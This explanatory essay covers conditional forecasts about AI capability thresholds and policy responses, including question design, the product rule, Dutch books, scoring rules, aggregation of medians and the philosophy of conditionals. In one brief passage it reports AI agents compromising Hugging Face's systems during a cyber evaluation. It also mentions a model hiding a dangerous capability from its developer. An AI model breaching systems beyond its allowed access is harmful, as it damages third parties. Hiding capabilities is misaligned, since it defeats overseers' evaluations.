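# If-Then Forecasts about AI Thresholds and Policy Responses, and Whether They Are Coherent

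## What is an if-then forecast about AI and policy?

An if-then forecast is an estimate of how probable one event is if another event happens, such as "If it snows tonight, there is a 70% chance that the schools close." In AI policy, the condition (the "if" part) is usually a threshold event, a defined development in the technology such as a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability or an accident that does serious harm. The outcome (the "then" part) is a policy response, a defined act by a government, or a joint act by AI companies, that may follow the threshold event.

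In 2023 the online forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had recently called for a six-month pause in leading AI development, held a two-day workshop for about twenty professional forecasters and subject experts. Among other questions, the participants considered whether the US would limit the computing power developers may use to train a model, and whether a "moderate AI catastrophe" would make such a limit more likely. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) gives a median forecast of 30% for limits by 2025 if the catastrophe came first, and 10% without assuming a catastrophe. The participants repeatedly explained the difference by describing a catastrophe as a "warning shot", a frightening event that can win support for measures politicians would otherwise avoid.

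### A hundred imagined futures

The workshop's deadline has passed, so this section uses an invented example to define its terms. Let A be the event that a leading developer declares by the end of 2028 that a model has reached its most severe capability level. Let B be the event that the US enacts a binding licensing law for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) by the end of 2029. An expert gives A a probability of 0.4, written P(A). She gives B a probability of 0.5 if A happens, written P(B given A), and 0.1 if A does not happen, written P(B given not A). These last two probabilities form a conditional pair, which is two forecasts of the same outcome under opposite suppositions.

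The numbers are easier to follow as counts. Out of 100 futures that the expert considers equally likely, a developer makes the declaration in 40, and the US passes the law in 20 of those 40. In the other 60, no developer makes the declaration, and the US passes the law in 6.

| | Law (B) | No law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration (A) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| No declaration | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

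The table also gives probabilities that the expert never stated. Both events happen in 20 of the 100 futures, so the joint probability, P(A and B), is 0.2. The law passes in 26 futures, with or without a declaration, so P(B) is 0.26. The conditional probability, P(B given A), counts only the 40 futures with a declaration, so it is 20 divided by 40, or 0.5. In conversation, "a declaration and then a law" sounds much like "a law, if there is a declaration", but the first describes the joint probability and the second describes the conditional probability.

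A conditional is also easy to read backwards. Of the 26 futures with a law, 20 contain a declaration, so P(A given B) is about 0.77. This is the probability that a declaration was made, given that the law passed. An official who has just read the declaration and wants to know whether the law will pass needs P(B given A) instead.

### Why planners want the conditional

People who work on AI policy disagree widely about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive, and this affects every unconditional forecast of a policy response. Suppose two experts both give the law a 50% chance if there is a declaration and a 10% chance if there isn't. The first puts the chance of a declaration at 10%, and the second puts it at 80%. The first expert's overall chance of the law is then 14% (10% × 50% + 90% × 10%), and the second's is 42% (80% × 50% + 20% × 10%). The experts disagree only about the technology,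 but an official who asked them only for the chance of the law would hear 14% and 42% and conclude that they disagree about Congress.

The conditional separates the two matters. An agency that might have to open a licensing office soon after a declaration can use the 0.5 whichever expert is right about the date, though it still needs some view of P(A) to decide how much to spend beforehand. In 2024 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quoted researchers who wanted a policy "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as particular capabilities or demonstrated harms, to candidate responses. An if-then forecast adds the probability that governments will adopt a given response if its condition occurs.

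P(B given not A) also matters, because a law can pass without any declaration. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that, at the end of November 2026, federal legislation on AI had largely stalled, but the Democrats, whose leaders had joined the calls for a bill, were to take control of both houses of Congress in January. A forecaster who thought this made a law more likely would raise both P(B given A) and P(B given not A). If the two became equal, learning of a declaration would not change a planner's estimate of the law's chances.

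Workshop participants also made some forecasts in the opposite direction, estimating how likely a dangerous development was if a government had or had not adopted some policy. Those estimates help people choose a policy, whereas the forecasts discussed here help people who expect a shock predict how governments will respond.

### A promise and an estimate

Many threshold events come from documents that are themselves in if-then form. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes commitments that tie a named capability to named safeguards. Once a model shows the capability, the developer must have the safeguards working, and must hold back development or release until it does. In his example, the capability, or tripwire, is being able to talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model may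 release it only in ways that keep a determined user from extracting this advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Karnofsky points out that people can agree to this while disagreeing about whether the danger is near, because the safeguards are required only once a model has the capability, and until then the commitment requires little beyond running tests.

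Commitments and forecasts therefore share a convenience, since neither requires an opinion on P(A). They differ in what they assert. A developer that makes a commitment promises a response, and it controls whether the response happens. A forecaster who answers an if-then question promises nothing and usually controls nothing; she estimates how often the response would follow. Promises can fail, and Karnofsky himself does not expect voluntary ones to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also discusses escape clauses, under which a developer may stop complying if a rival outside the scheme comes close to building something more capable. A forecaster has to allow for all of that. (Abaluck, an economist whose proposal comes up again below, would join the two forms and let forecasts themselves set off regulation.)

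OpenAI's rules show how much a company's promise to act can differ from the estimated probability that it will. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and defines a High and a Critical level for each. If a model reaches the Critical level, the framework calls for OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In 2025, someone who trusted the framework might have given a 0.95 probability that OpenAI would halt development if it rated a model Critical.

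The condition came true on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release and paused certain training for two weeks. It attributed the pause, however, to an incident in which its agents compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, rather than to the threshold. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, a large training run resumed on 28 August, and the September announcement declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI arguably kept its word, because its framework requires a halt only until the safeguards exist, but one could also say that development never wholly stopped. The forecast of 0.95 would be nearly right or badly wrong depending on what counts as a halt, which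 the imagined question did not define.

### What the question has to fix

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, says conditional forecasts should be as specific as the contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, two exchanges where people bet on events. He lists five things to specify: the conditioning event, the outcome and its severity, the time horizon, the population or territory that counts, and the causal role of the model. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future model before June 2028 without certain biological safeguards. The outcome is an incident anywhere in the world that kills at least a million people by June 2029, and access to the model must have contributed substantially to it.

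The invented question about a declaration and a licensing law falls well short of that. Read literally, its condition has already been met, because OpenAI declared Astra Critical in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports a second such model in November. For the condition to still be open, A must name a developer, a risk category and a starting date. It must also name a version of the rules, because a level could keep its name while its definition changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework.

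The word "declares" also needs a careful definition. Three and a half weeks before the designation, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra. A lenient judge would have counted that as the declaration, while a strict one would have waited until September.

Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. No outsider has to agree. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, argues that in the self-improvement category the company certifies itself against a line that nobody can measure. One test for the Critical level is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained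 for "several months", and the post objects that OpenAI has defined neither the size of a generation nor the number of months. The probability that a company declares a threshold crossed can therefore differ from the probability that the capability exists, especially if the company fears that a declaration will lead to a law.

The workshop's condition has a similar complication. The workshop defined a "moderate catastrophe" with no minimum death toll, as a disaster, or a series of them within thirty days, that led a head of state or a senior official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. Anyone who assumes this condition also assumes that some government is paying attention, which by itself should raise the chance of a policy response.

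The outcome needs the same treatment, because proposals for American law differ in kind. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, set out his principles for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The list in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) includes risk assessments, independent auditors and speed limits on self-improvement, but the word "licence" does not appear in it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), though, his plan would let the government block models that testers find unsafe, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Two forecasters with identical views of Congress could give B quite different probabilities if they disagree about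 whether a power to block models, or a ban, counts as a licence.

Besides closing the question, the deadlines affect how long Congress has to act after a declaration. If A is due by the end of 2028 and B by the end of 2029, a declaration in January 2027 leaves Congress almost three years, and one in December 2028 leaves it about twelve months. The expert's 0.5 is an average over all the possible declaration dates. A planner who cares about speed would do better to ask for the chance of a law within a year of the declaration.

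The invented question also allows the law to come before the declaration. Suppose that in 4 of the 20 futures with both events, Congress legislates in 2027 and the declaration follows in 2028. Those 4 count towards P(B given A) even though the law was not a response to the declaration. The share of declarations followed by a law is only 16 in 40, or 0.4. Adding "after the declaration" to B would fix the order but make the other half of the pair useless, since no law can come after a declaration that never happens. It also wouldn't show that the law was a response, because a law passed in 2028, after a declaration, might be due entirely to the change of control in Congress. Abaluck's item on causal role is meant for such cases, but it requires a judge to decide what caused the law.

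The simplest way to fix the invented question is to count any law within the dates, so that B is the same event in every row of the table. The full question then reads as follows.

| Part | Short wording | Full wording |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (A) | A leading developer declares that a model has reached its most severe capability level | OpenAI states publicly that a model meets the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in its April 2025 framework; "cannot rule out" does not count |
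| Dates for A | By the end of 2028 | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 |
| Outcome (B) | The US enacts a binding licensing law for frontier AI | A federal statute forbids companies to train or release models above a stated scale without a government permit |
| Dates for B | By the end of 2029 | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029 |
| Order | Unstated | The law counts whether it comes before or after the declaration |
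| Judge | Unstated | A panel, named in advance, rules from OpenAI's statements and the text of the law |

Suppose an expert gives A a probability of 0.4 and B given A a probability of 0.5. Some pages later, the questionnaire asks how likely it is that both happen, and she answers 0.3. Her first two answers imply 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so an observer can see that her answers are inconsistent without knowing anything about AI or Congress. Forecasts are coherent when the probabilities a person gives for A, for B, for B under each supposition, and for both together agree with one another. An expert whose forecasts are coherent may still misjudge Congress, but when they are incoherent, as here, an official can't tell whether she believes the probability of both is 0.2 or 0.3.

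## When are if-then forecasts coherent?

The expert who answered 0.3 for both events broke the product rule, one of five rules that apply to if-then questions. All five come from counting the same imagined futures in different ways. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes four of them among its ten tests. The fifth, Bayes' rule, follows from the product rule.

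| Rule | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.26 |
| Limits on a joint probability | P(A and B) is no more than the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 1 or 0, whichever is larger | Between 0 and 0.26 |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ÷ P(B) | 0.2 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.77 |
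| Deadlines | P(B by an earlier date) ≤ P(B by a later date) | If a law by the end of 2029 gets 0.26, a law by the end of 2030 must get at least 0.26 |

The expert's three answers violate the product rule, so at least one must change, but the rule doesn't determine which. If she is sure of her 0.4 for a declaration and her 0.3 for both a declaration and a law, her probability of a law given a declaration should be 0.75 (0.3 ÷ 0.4). If she is sure of that 0.3 and her 0.5 for a law given a declaration, her probability of a declaration should be 0.6 (0.3 ÷ 0.5).

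By total probability, P(B) is an average of P(B given A) and P(B given not A), weighted by the chances of A and not A. The law's overall chance therefore has to lie between 0.1 and 0.5, however likely she thinks A is. An answer of 0.3 would commit her to a P(A) of 0.5, and no P(A) could justify 0.6. The two conditional probabilities need not add up to 1, because they concern different futures. The test is weak if nobody asks her for P(B given not A), because the law could then pass in anywhere from none to all of the 60 futures without a declaration, and any P(B) from 0.2 to 0.8 would fit her other answers.

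The limits on a joint probability rule out only large errors. The expert's 0.3 is too high because her conditional pair implies a probability of 0.26 for the law, and a declaration with a law cannot be likelier than a law. But 0.05 and 0.25 would both be within the limits, although the first implies only a 1-in-8 chance of a law after a declaration and the second implies 5 in 8. The lower limit matters when both events are likely. If 80 of the 100 futures contain a declaration and 70 contain a law, at least 50 must contain both.

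By Bayes' rule, if a declaration raises the expert's probability of a law from 0.26 to 0.5, then learning of a law must raise her probability of a declaration by the same factor, from 0.4 to 0.77. This surprises people who think of the condition as a cause. It holds even if she believes that laws never cause declarations, because a law is still evidence about whether a declaration occurs.

The deadline rule applies to outcomes and joint probabilities, but not to the date in a condition. Suppose 10 of the 40 declarations come in 2027, and the law passes in 7 of those 10 futures. The chance of a law given a declaration by the end of 2027 is then 0.7, while the chance given a declaration by the end of 2028 is still 0.5. The expert has made no mistake in giving the earlier date the higher probability, because Congress has longer to act after an early declaration.

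### Betting against the expert

The classic argument for obeying these rules treats probabilities as prices. If the expert gives an event a probability of 0.3, she should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $0.30, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. In the version in Gillies's *The subjective theory*, she must name her price before she learns whether she will be buying or selling. If she knew, she would quote too low as a buyer and too high as a seller.

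A bookmaker who knows the expert's three answers, but knows no more than she does about AI or Congress, can make three trades with her.

1. He sells her a ticket that pays $1 if A and B both happen. She pays $0.30.
2. He buys from her, for $0.50, a called-off bet on B. She owes him $1 if the declaration and the law both happen, and nothing if the declaration comes without a law. If there is no declaration, she refunds his $0.50.
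3. He sells her half a ticket on "not A", which pays her $0.50 if there is no declaration. Her probability for "not A" is 0.6, so she pays $0.30.

With his last two trades, he has built a copy of the joint ticket. If there is a declaration, the called-off bet pays him the same as a joint ticket. If there is none, he gets a $0.50 refund, which he pays back to her on the half ticket. The copy costs him $0.20 ($0.50 less $0.30), and he has sold her the joint ticket itself for $0.30.

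| Bookmaker's money | At the start | Declaration and law | Declaration, no law | No declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ticket, sold | +0.30 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Called-off bet, bought | −0.50 | +1.00 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Half ticket on "not A", sold | +0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Total | +0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He keeps $0.10 whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by her own probabilities but together lose her money in every outcome. His profit equals the gap between her joint probability and the product of her other two answers. If she had said 0.1 for both events happening, he would have reversed all three trades and again made $0.10. If she had said 0.2, he would have made nothing in either direction.

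At coherent prices, no other combination of tickets guarantees the bookmaker a profit. Gillies proves this by averaging the bookmaker's gains over the expert's own futures, which here are 20 with both events, 20 with only a declaration, and 60 with no declaration. At her prices, each ticket's average gain is zero, so the average gain of any bundle is too, and gains that average zero cannot all be positive. Kemeny and Lehman each published a general proof in 1955.

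Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the idea independently. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, wrote in 1926 that someone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability could have "a book made against him". De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, reached the same view by 1928 and later based the argument for conditional probabilities on the called-off bet. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, found such a bet in a 1928 typescript, where de Finetti imagines someone betting that a coin will show heads if he throws it. If he never throws it, he cannot claim to have won. De Finetti gave the full derivation in *La prévision* (1937). He wrote the bookmaker's gains in the three possible outcomes as three equations and showed that, unless the prices obey the product rule, the bookmaker can choose stakes that make all three gains positive.

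De Finetti treats P(B given A) as a price in its own right, so he has to prove the product rule. The more common approach, which goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov in 1933, defines P(B given A) as P(A and B) divided by P(A). If survey researchers ask experts for P(A) and P(A and B) and calculate the conditional by division, the three numbers will satisfy the product rule whatever the experts believe. Researchers can test whether experts follow the rule only if they also ask for the conditional separately.

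### But nobody is betting

Respondents to a survey on AI policy won't be approached by a bookmaker, and they could refuse to bet if they were. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* compares the threat to the risk of a painful death in Venice, which people can avoid by not going there but which is no reason to stay at home. Ramsey's own reply, which Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt later developed, is that the bookmaker only illustrates a fault that exists without him. The expert values one of the joint ticket and its copy at $0.30 and the other at $0.20, although both pay exactly the same in every future. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". An official who would never bet against her still has to choose between the two values.

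The reply assumes that her price for several bets together is the sum of her prices for each, and critics doubt that it has to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Small stakes mostly avoid this problem, although Ramsey worried that people would not think hard about trifles. Gillies thinks stakes can be large enough to hold a person's attention but too small to hurt. The three trades above seem to be the right size for someone who can spare a dollar.

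The price of a called-off bet can differ from the conditional probability. Hájek adapts an example about spies. You may think it very unlikely that you would know the CIA was watching you, if it was. Yet a called-off bet on your knowing would be worth a lot, because once you learn that the condition is met, you have won. The same problem arises for AI policy forecasts such as "if a model is hiding a dangerous capability, its developer will find out". A forecaster could give that a low probability and still pay nearly full price for the bet, because nobody could settle it until somebody had found out. The condition in the running example is a public declaration, so the problem doesn't arise there.

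Reversing the three trades would guarantee the expert a $0.10 gain, which seems to make incoherence an advantage. Hájek calls such a set of trades a "Czech book". He answers the objection by supposing that people accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. Coherent people can then also collect sure gains when someone offers them, but only incoherent people are open to sure losses.

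Brian Hedden found a gap in the argument. Calling a bet fair by someone's own probabilities normally assumes that their probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, which is part of what the argument is supposed to prove. The third trade relies on this assumption, pricing "not A" at 0.6 because the expert gave A 0.4. Gillies's version of the book avoids it by replacing the half ticket on "not A" with half a ticket on A, which the bookmaker buys from her for $0.20, and he still gains $0.10. Hedden's general objection remains, but it has little force against this expert, who is unlikely to deny that a declaration either comes or doesn't.

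A deeper objection is that losing money on bets doesn't show that the beliefs behind them are faulty. David Christensen observed that if the police tortured everyone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability, it would be unwise to hold such beliefs, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with the beliefs themselves. De Finetti came to think that betting belonged to the theory of games, and he later turned to scoring rules, which are formulas that score a forecast by comparing it with what happened.

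Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argued for coherence on the basis of accuracy, without appealing to money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the modern form of the result is that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better in every possible state of the world, while no coherent set has a rival that scores better in every state. The scoring formula must be continuous, so that small changes in a forecast don't make the score jump, and it must be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects her best score from stating her true probability.

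To see this with the expert's answers, we can give each one a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty on the conditional applies only if the declaration happens. We can then compare her answers with 0.43 for A, 0.56 for B given A, and their product, 0.2408, for both.

| Total penalty | Declaration and law | Declaration, no law | No declaration |
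|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) | 1.100 | 0.700 | 0.250 |
| Coherent rival (0.43, 0.56, 0.2408) | 1.095 | 0.696 | 0.243 |

The rival set of forecasts does better in every column, and she could have worked that out before the deadline. But the improvement is tiny, and other coherent sets would also beat hers, so the argument gives her a reason to change her forecasts without showing which coherent set to adopt.

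The accuracy argument has critics too. In *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, Maher found two of Joyce's six assumptions about accuracy implausible and showed that the argument fails without them. Later proofs use weaker assumptions, but they still need some. Ben Levinstein objects that how much accuracy about something matters can depend on how the world turns out, and that the proof fails if the penalties for inaccuracy vary in that way. Policy forecasts seem to be such a case, since an agency cares far more about having an accurate P(B given A) in futures where a declaration is made.

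Neither argument proves that every incoherent person is irrational. The betting argument arguably shows only that such a person has given the same thing two different values, but that seems to be enough reason to want coherence in forecasts that other people will use.

### Coherent people, incoherent medians

Most published forecasts are group medians, but the coherence rules apply to the beliefs of one person at one time.

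| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

Each forecaster's row obeys the product rule exactly, but the medians in the bottom row do not, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. The median comes from a different person in each column, so no forecaster holds the beliefs in the bottom row. If a forecasting platform offered bets at those medians, a bookmaker could make a certain profit of $0.07 from it, even though no forecaster had made a mistake. Christensen similarly points out that a married couple's separate opinions may expose them jointly to a Dutch book even though each spouse is consistent.

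Averaging helps only if the group averages before dividing. A weighted average of coherent sets of probabilities is always coherent, so the group can average P(A), which gives 0.533, and P(A and B), which gives 0.243, then divide the second by the first to get a conditional of about 0.46. Averaging the three conditionals directly also gives 0.533, which is inconsistent with the other two averages. The 0.46 is lower because dividing the averages gives more weight to forecasters who think the declaration is likely. Forecaster 1 is almost sure that a law would follow a declaration, but her conditional gets very little weight because she doubts there will be one.

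Medians can also hide incoherence. If three people answer (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.1), each of them violates the product rule, but their medians of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 satisfy it. Checking whether a panel is coherent therefore requires the individual answers.

### Innocent explanations

An official who finds 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 in a published survey should check whether the three numbers are answers to matching questions before concluding that the experts contradicted themselves.

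The 0.4 and the 0.3 may come from different groups of people. For example, a hundred respondents might have estimated the chance of a declaration, while only the thirty who follow Congress went on to estimate the chance of both events. Those thirty may think a declaration more likely than the other seventy do.

The definitions may have shifted between questions. The conditional question might cover only a licensing law, while the joint question might cover any binding federal statute on frontier AI. If Congress passes a licensing law in 20 of the 40 futures with a declaration, and some weaker statute in 10 more, then the conditional forecast of 0.5 and the joint forecast of 0.3 are both right. A joint question with a deadline a year later could produce the same gap.

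Rounding can explain only small inconsistencies. If an expert rounds to the nearest tenth, her 0.4 might mean anything from 0.35 to 0.45, and her 0.5 anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The largest possible product is just under 0.25, the lowest value she would round to 0.3. Rounding could therefore explain a joint answer of 0.2, but it just fails to explain 0.3. The size of the inconsistency that rounding can explain depends on how finely people answer. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, had language models report four decimal places and calculated that rounding could give a bookmaker at most 0.00005 per dollar of total stakes. By the same calculation, answers in tenths would allow him up to 0.05.

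People's answers also fluctuate. Paleka and colleagues remark that nobody should discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and they count a pair of forecasts as inconsistent only when the discrepancy exceeds a set size. For two parties' chances of winning the same election, the threshold is a total of about 110%. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.2 differ by much more than ordinary fluctuation, but forecasts of 0.21 and 0.2 don't.

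An expert may also give her answers on different dates. In the spring, she might give a 0.4 chance of a declaration and a 0.5 chance of a law if there is one. In December, after an election that changed control of Congress, she might give a 0.3 chance that both will happen. If her chance of a law after a declaration has risen to 0.75, her new answers are coherent, and so were her old ones. Philosophers disagree more about how she should update when the condition comes true. Under the usual rule, if she learns that A has happened, and nothing else, her new probability for B should be her old P(B given A), which was 0.5. David Lewis defended this rule with a Dutch book argument that uses bets made at different times, and more philosophers reject that argument than reject the basic one. In practice, nobody learns only that a developer has made a declaration. The expert would also learn which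 developer it was, how it explained itself and what Congress was busy with that week, so a forecast of 0.35 on the day would not show that her earlier 0.5 was incoherent.

### Coherent and wrong

Forecasters can also be coherent without knowing much about what they are forecasting. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. He will pass any test of coherence because all his answers fit that one outcome. The three forecasters with the mismatched medians were coherent too, and they gave chances of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 that a law would follow a declaration. If legislatures turned out to act after only one in ten such declarations, all three estimates would have been too high.

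The accuracy argument guarantees only that some coherent set of numbers beats an incoherent forecaster's. Another person's coherent numbers may be much worse than hers. Suppose a rival gives a probability of 0.99 to the declaration, 0.99 to a law given the declaration, and 0.98 to both together, and no declaration comes. Under the scoring used above, his penalty is 1.94, while the penalty for the expert who contradicted herself is 0.25.

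## What do people take "if" to mean when they judge its probability?

The expert's answers of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 break the product rule only if her 0.5 is a conditional probability. Suppose the questionnaire asked her, "How likely is it that if a leading developer makes the declaration, the US will pass a licensing law?" She could have understood "if" in at least three ways.

She could give the conditional probability, 0.5. She could hear "if" as something close to "and" and give the joint probability, 0.2. Or she could read "if A, then B" as the material conditional of logic textbooks, which is false only when A happens and B doesn't. The material conditional is true in the 20 futures with both events and in all 60 futures without a declaration, so its probability is 0.8.

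The gaps between these answers change with the chance of a declaration. In the table below, the law always has a 50% chance after a declaration.

| Reading of "if A, then B" | P(A) = 0.1 | P(A) = 0.4 | P(A) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional: B, among futures with A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint: A and B | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Material: not A, or B | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Two experts who agree about Congress but disagree about the technology will give the same answer only if both use the conditional reading. On the other readings, their disagreement about the technology affects their answers.

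A joint probability can't exceed P(A), and "not A, or B" can't be less probable than "not A". Someone who gives a declaration a probability of 0.4 would therefore answer at most 0.4 on the joint reading and at least 0.6 on the material one. The expert's 0.5 falls between the two, so neither misreading of "if" can explain her 0.3. A misreading might explain other people's answers, though. If a colleague answers 0.4 for the declaration, 0.2 for the "if" question and 0.2 for both events, he looks incoherent, because the product rule gives 0.08 for both. But if he heard "and", he gave the same answer to the same question twice. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* gives an example for the material reading: 0.9 for A, 0.8 for "if A, then B" and 0.7 for B. These numbers are coherent if "if" means "not A, or B", but not on the conditional reading, because A and B together would have a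 probability of 0.72, which is more than B has alone.

### Supposing the condition

The case for the conditional reading goes back to a 1929 remark by Ramsey. He wrote that when two people argue about "If p, will q?" and neither knows whether p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. The expert would suppose that a developer has made the declaration, keep her other beliefs about Congress that are compatible with it, and judge how likely the law then seems. Philosophers call this procedure the Ramsey test, and its result is her P(B given A).

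From 1965 the philosopher Ernest Adams built a logic of conditionals on this idea. Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, separates two claims that people often confuse. Adams's thesis is that "if A, then B" is acceptable to the degree that B is probable given A. The Equation is that the *probability* of "if A, then B" equals the probability of B given A. A survey that asks experts whether they accept an if-statement relies on Adams's thesis, while one that asks how probable the statement is relies on the Equation.

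The material reading has the awkward consequence that a conditional becomes more probable as its condition becomes less probable. *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* illustrates this with a fair coin. "If we spin the coin 100 times, we will get 100 heads" would become almost certain once it was clear that nobody would spin it 100 times. Dorothy Edgington, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), imagines being 90% sure that Sue won't get a job offer and thinking it only 10% likely that Sue would decline one. On the material reading, "if Sue gets the offer, she will decline it" has a probability of 91%. In AI policy, someone who thought a declaration very unlikely would have to consider nearly every prediction about what would follow it very probable, including both that Congress would license frontier AI and that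 it would refuse to.

Some philosophers have nevertheless defended the material reading. Paul Grice argued that the odd conditionals it counts as true are true but misleading, just as it is misleading to say that John is in the pub or the library when you know he is in the pub. Jackson (1979) also tried to explain the odd cases by the rules for when it is proper to assert something. Edgington replies that the oddity lies in what people believe as well as in what it would be helpful to say. She suggests asking a cooperative person who understands that you only want her opinion. Survey respondents are in much the same position, so a survey designer can't rely much on Grice's defense.

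### Lewis's triviality argument

In 1976 David Lewis proved that the Equation fails if "if A, then B" (written A→B) is an ordinary statement, one that is true in some futures and false in others and whose meaning doesn't depend on what the speaker believes. The proof starts by supposing that the Equation holds for the expert now and would still hold after she learned something new.

1. The law either passes or doesn't, so by total probability P(A→B) = P(A→B given B) × P(B) + P(A→B given not B) × P(not B).
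2. Suppose she learns that the law has passed. She is now certain of the law, and would still be certain of it on the supposition of a declaration. By the Equation, P(A→B given B) = 1.
3. Suppose she learns instead that the law has not passed. On the supposition of a declaration there is still no law, so P(A→B given not B) = 0.
4. Putting these into the first line gives P(A→B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B), which is P(B).

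The probability of the conditional would always equal the probability of the outcome alone. In the running example, the conditional's probability would have to be both 0.5, by the Equation, and 0.26, by the proof.

The conflict is easier to see if we mark the futures in which A→B is true. It is true in the 20 futures with a declaration and a law, and false in the 20 with a declaration and no law. To reach a probability of 0.5, it must also be true in 30 of the 60 futures without a declaration. But by step 2 it is true in all 6 of those that contain a law, and by step 3 it is false in the other 54. It is therefore true in only 26 futures, when a probability of 0.5 requires 50. Lewis called this a triviality result because the Equation holds only for someone whose beliefs are too simple to allow three incompatible possibilities, such as a declaration with a law, a declaration without one, and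 no declaration.

Alan Hájek found a related problem in 1989 that doesn't depend on anyone learning anything. Suppose those three possibilities are the only futures and are equally likely. The law then has a conditional probability of one half, but a statement that is true in some of the three futures has a probability of one third or two thirds, never a half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, Hájek showed that for any finite set of three or more possible futures, there are more conditional probabilities than probabilities of statements to match them.

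### Ways around it

In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, Lewis (1986) showed that a similar contradiction follows even if people learn only highly specific things from a finite list. This answers the objection that nobody's total evidence is as unspecific as "no law passed", so step 3 describes something that never happens. He also proved a version in which people only raise the probability of their evidence, which answers the objection that sensible people never become completely certain of it.

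He acknowledges, though, that his arguments do not rule out the reply that "if A, then B" has a different meaning for people with different beliefs. On this view, the expert's conditional can be true in one set of futures today and in another set after she reads the news. A drawback seems to be that two experts who argue over "if there is a declaration, there will be a law" may not be arguing about the same statement.

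Adams and Edgington give up the assumption that a conditional has a truth value. Edgington (1986) argues that, whatever truth condition one proposes for a conditional, a person can be in a position to accept one without the other. On this view, the expert's 0.5 is her confidence that there will be a law, supposing there is a declaration, and not the probability that some further claim is true. Fitelson (2019), in *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, defends Adams's thesis differently. He thinks Lewis demanded too much of a rule of rational belief, more than Lewis himself later demanded in other contexts.

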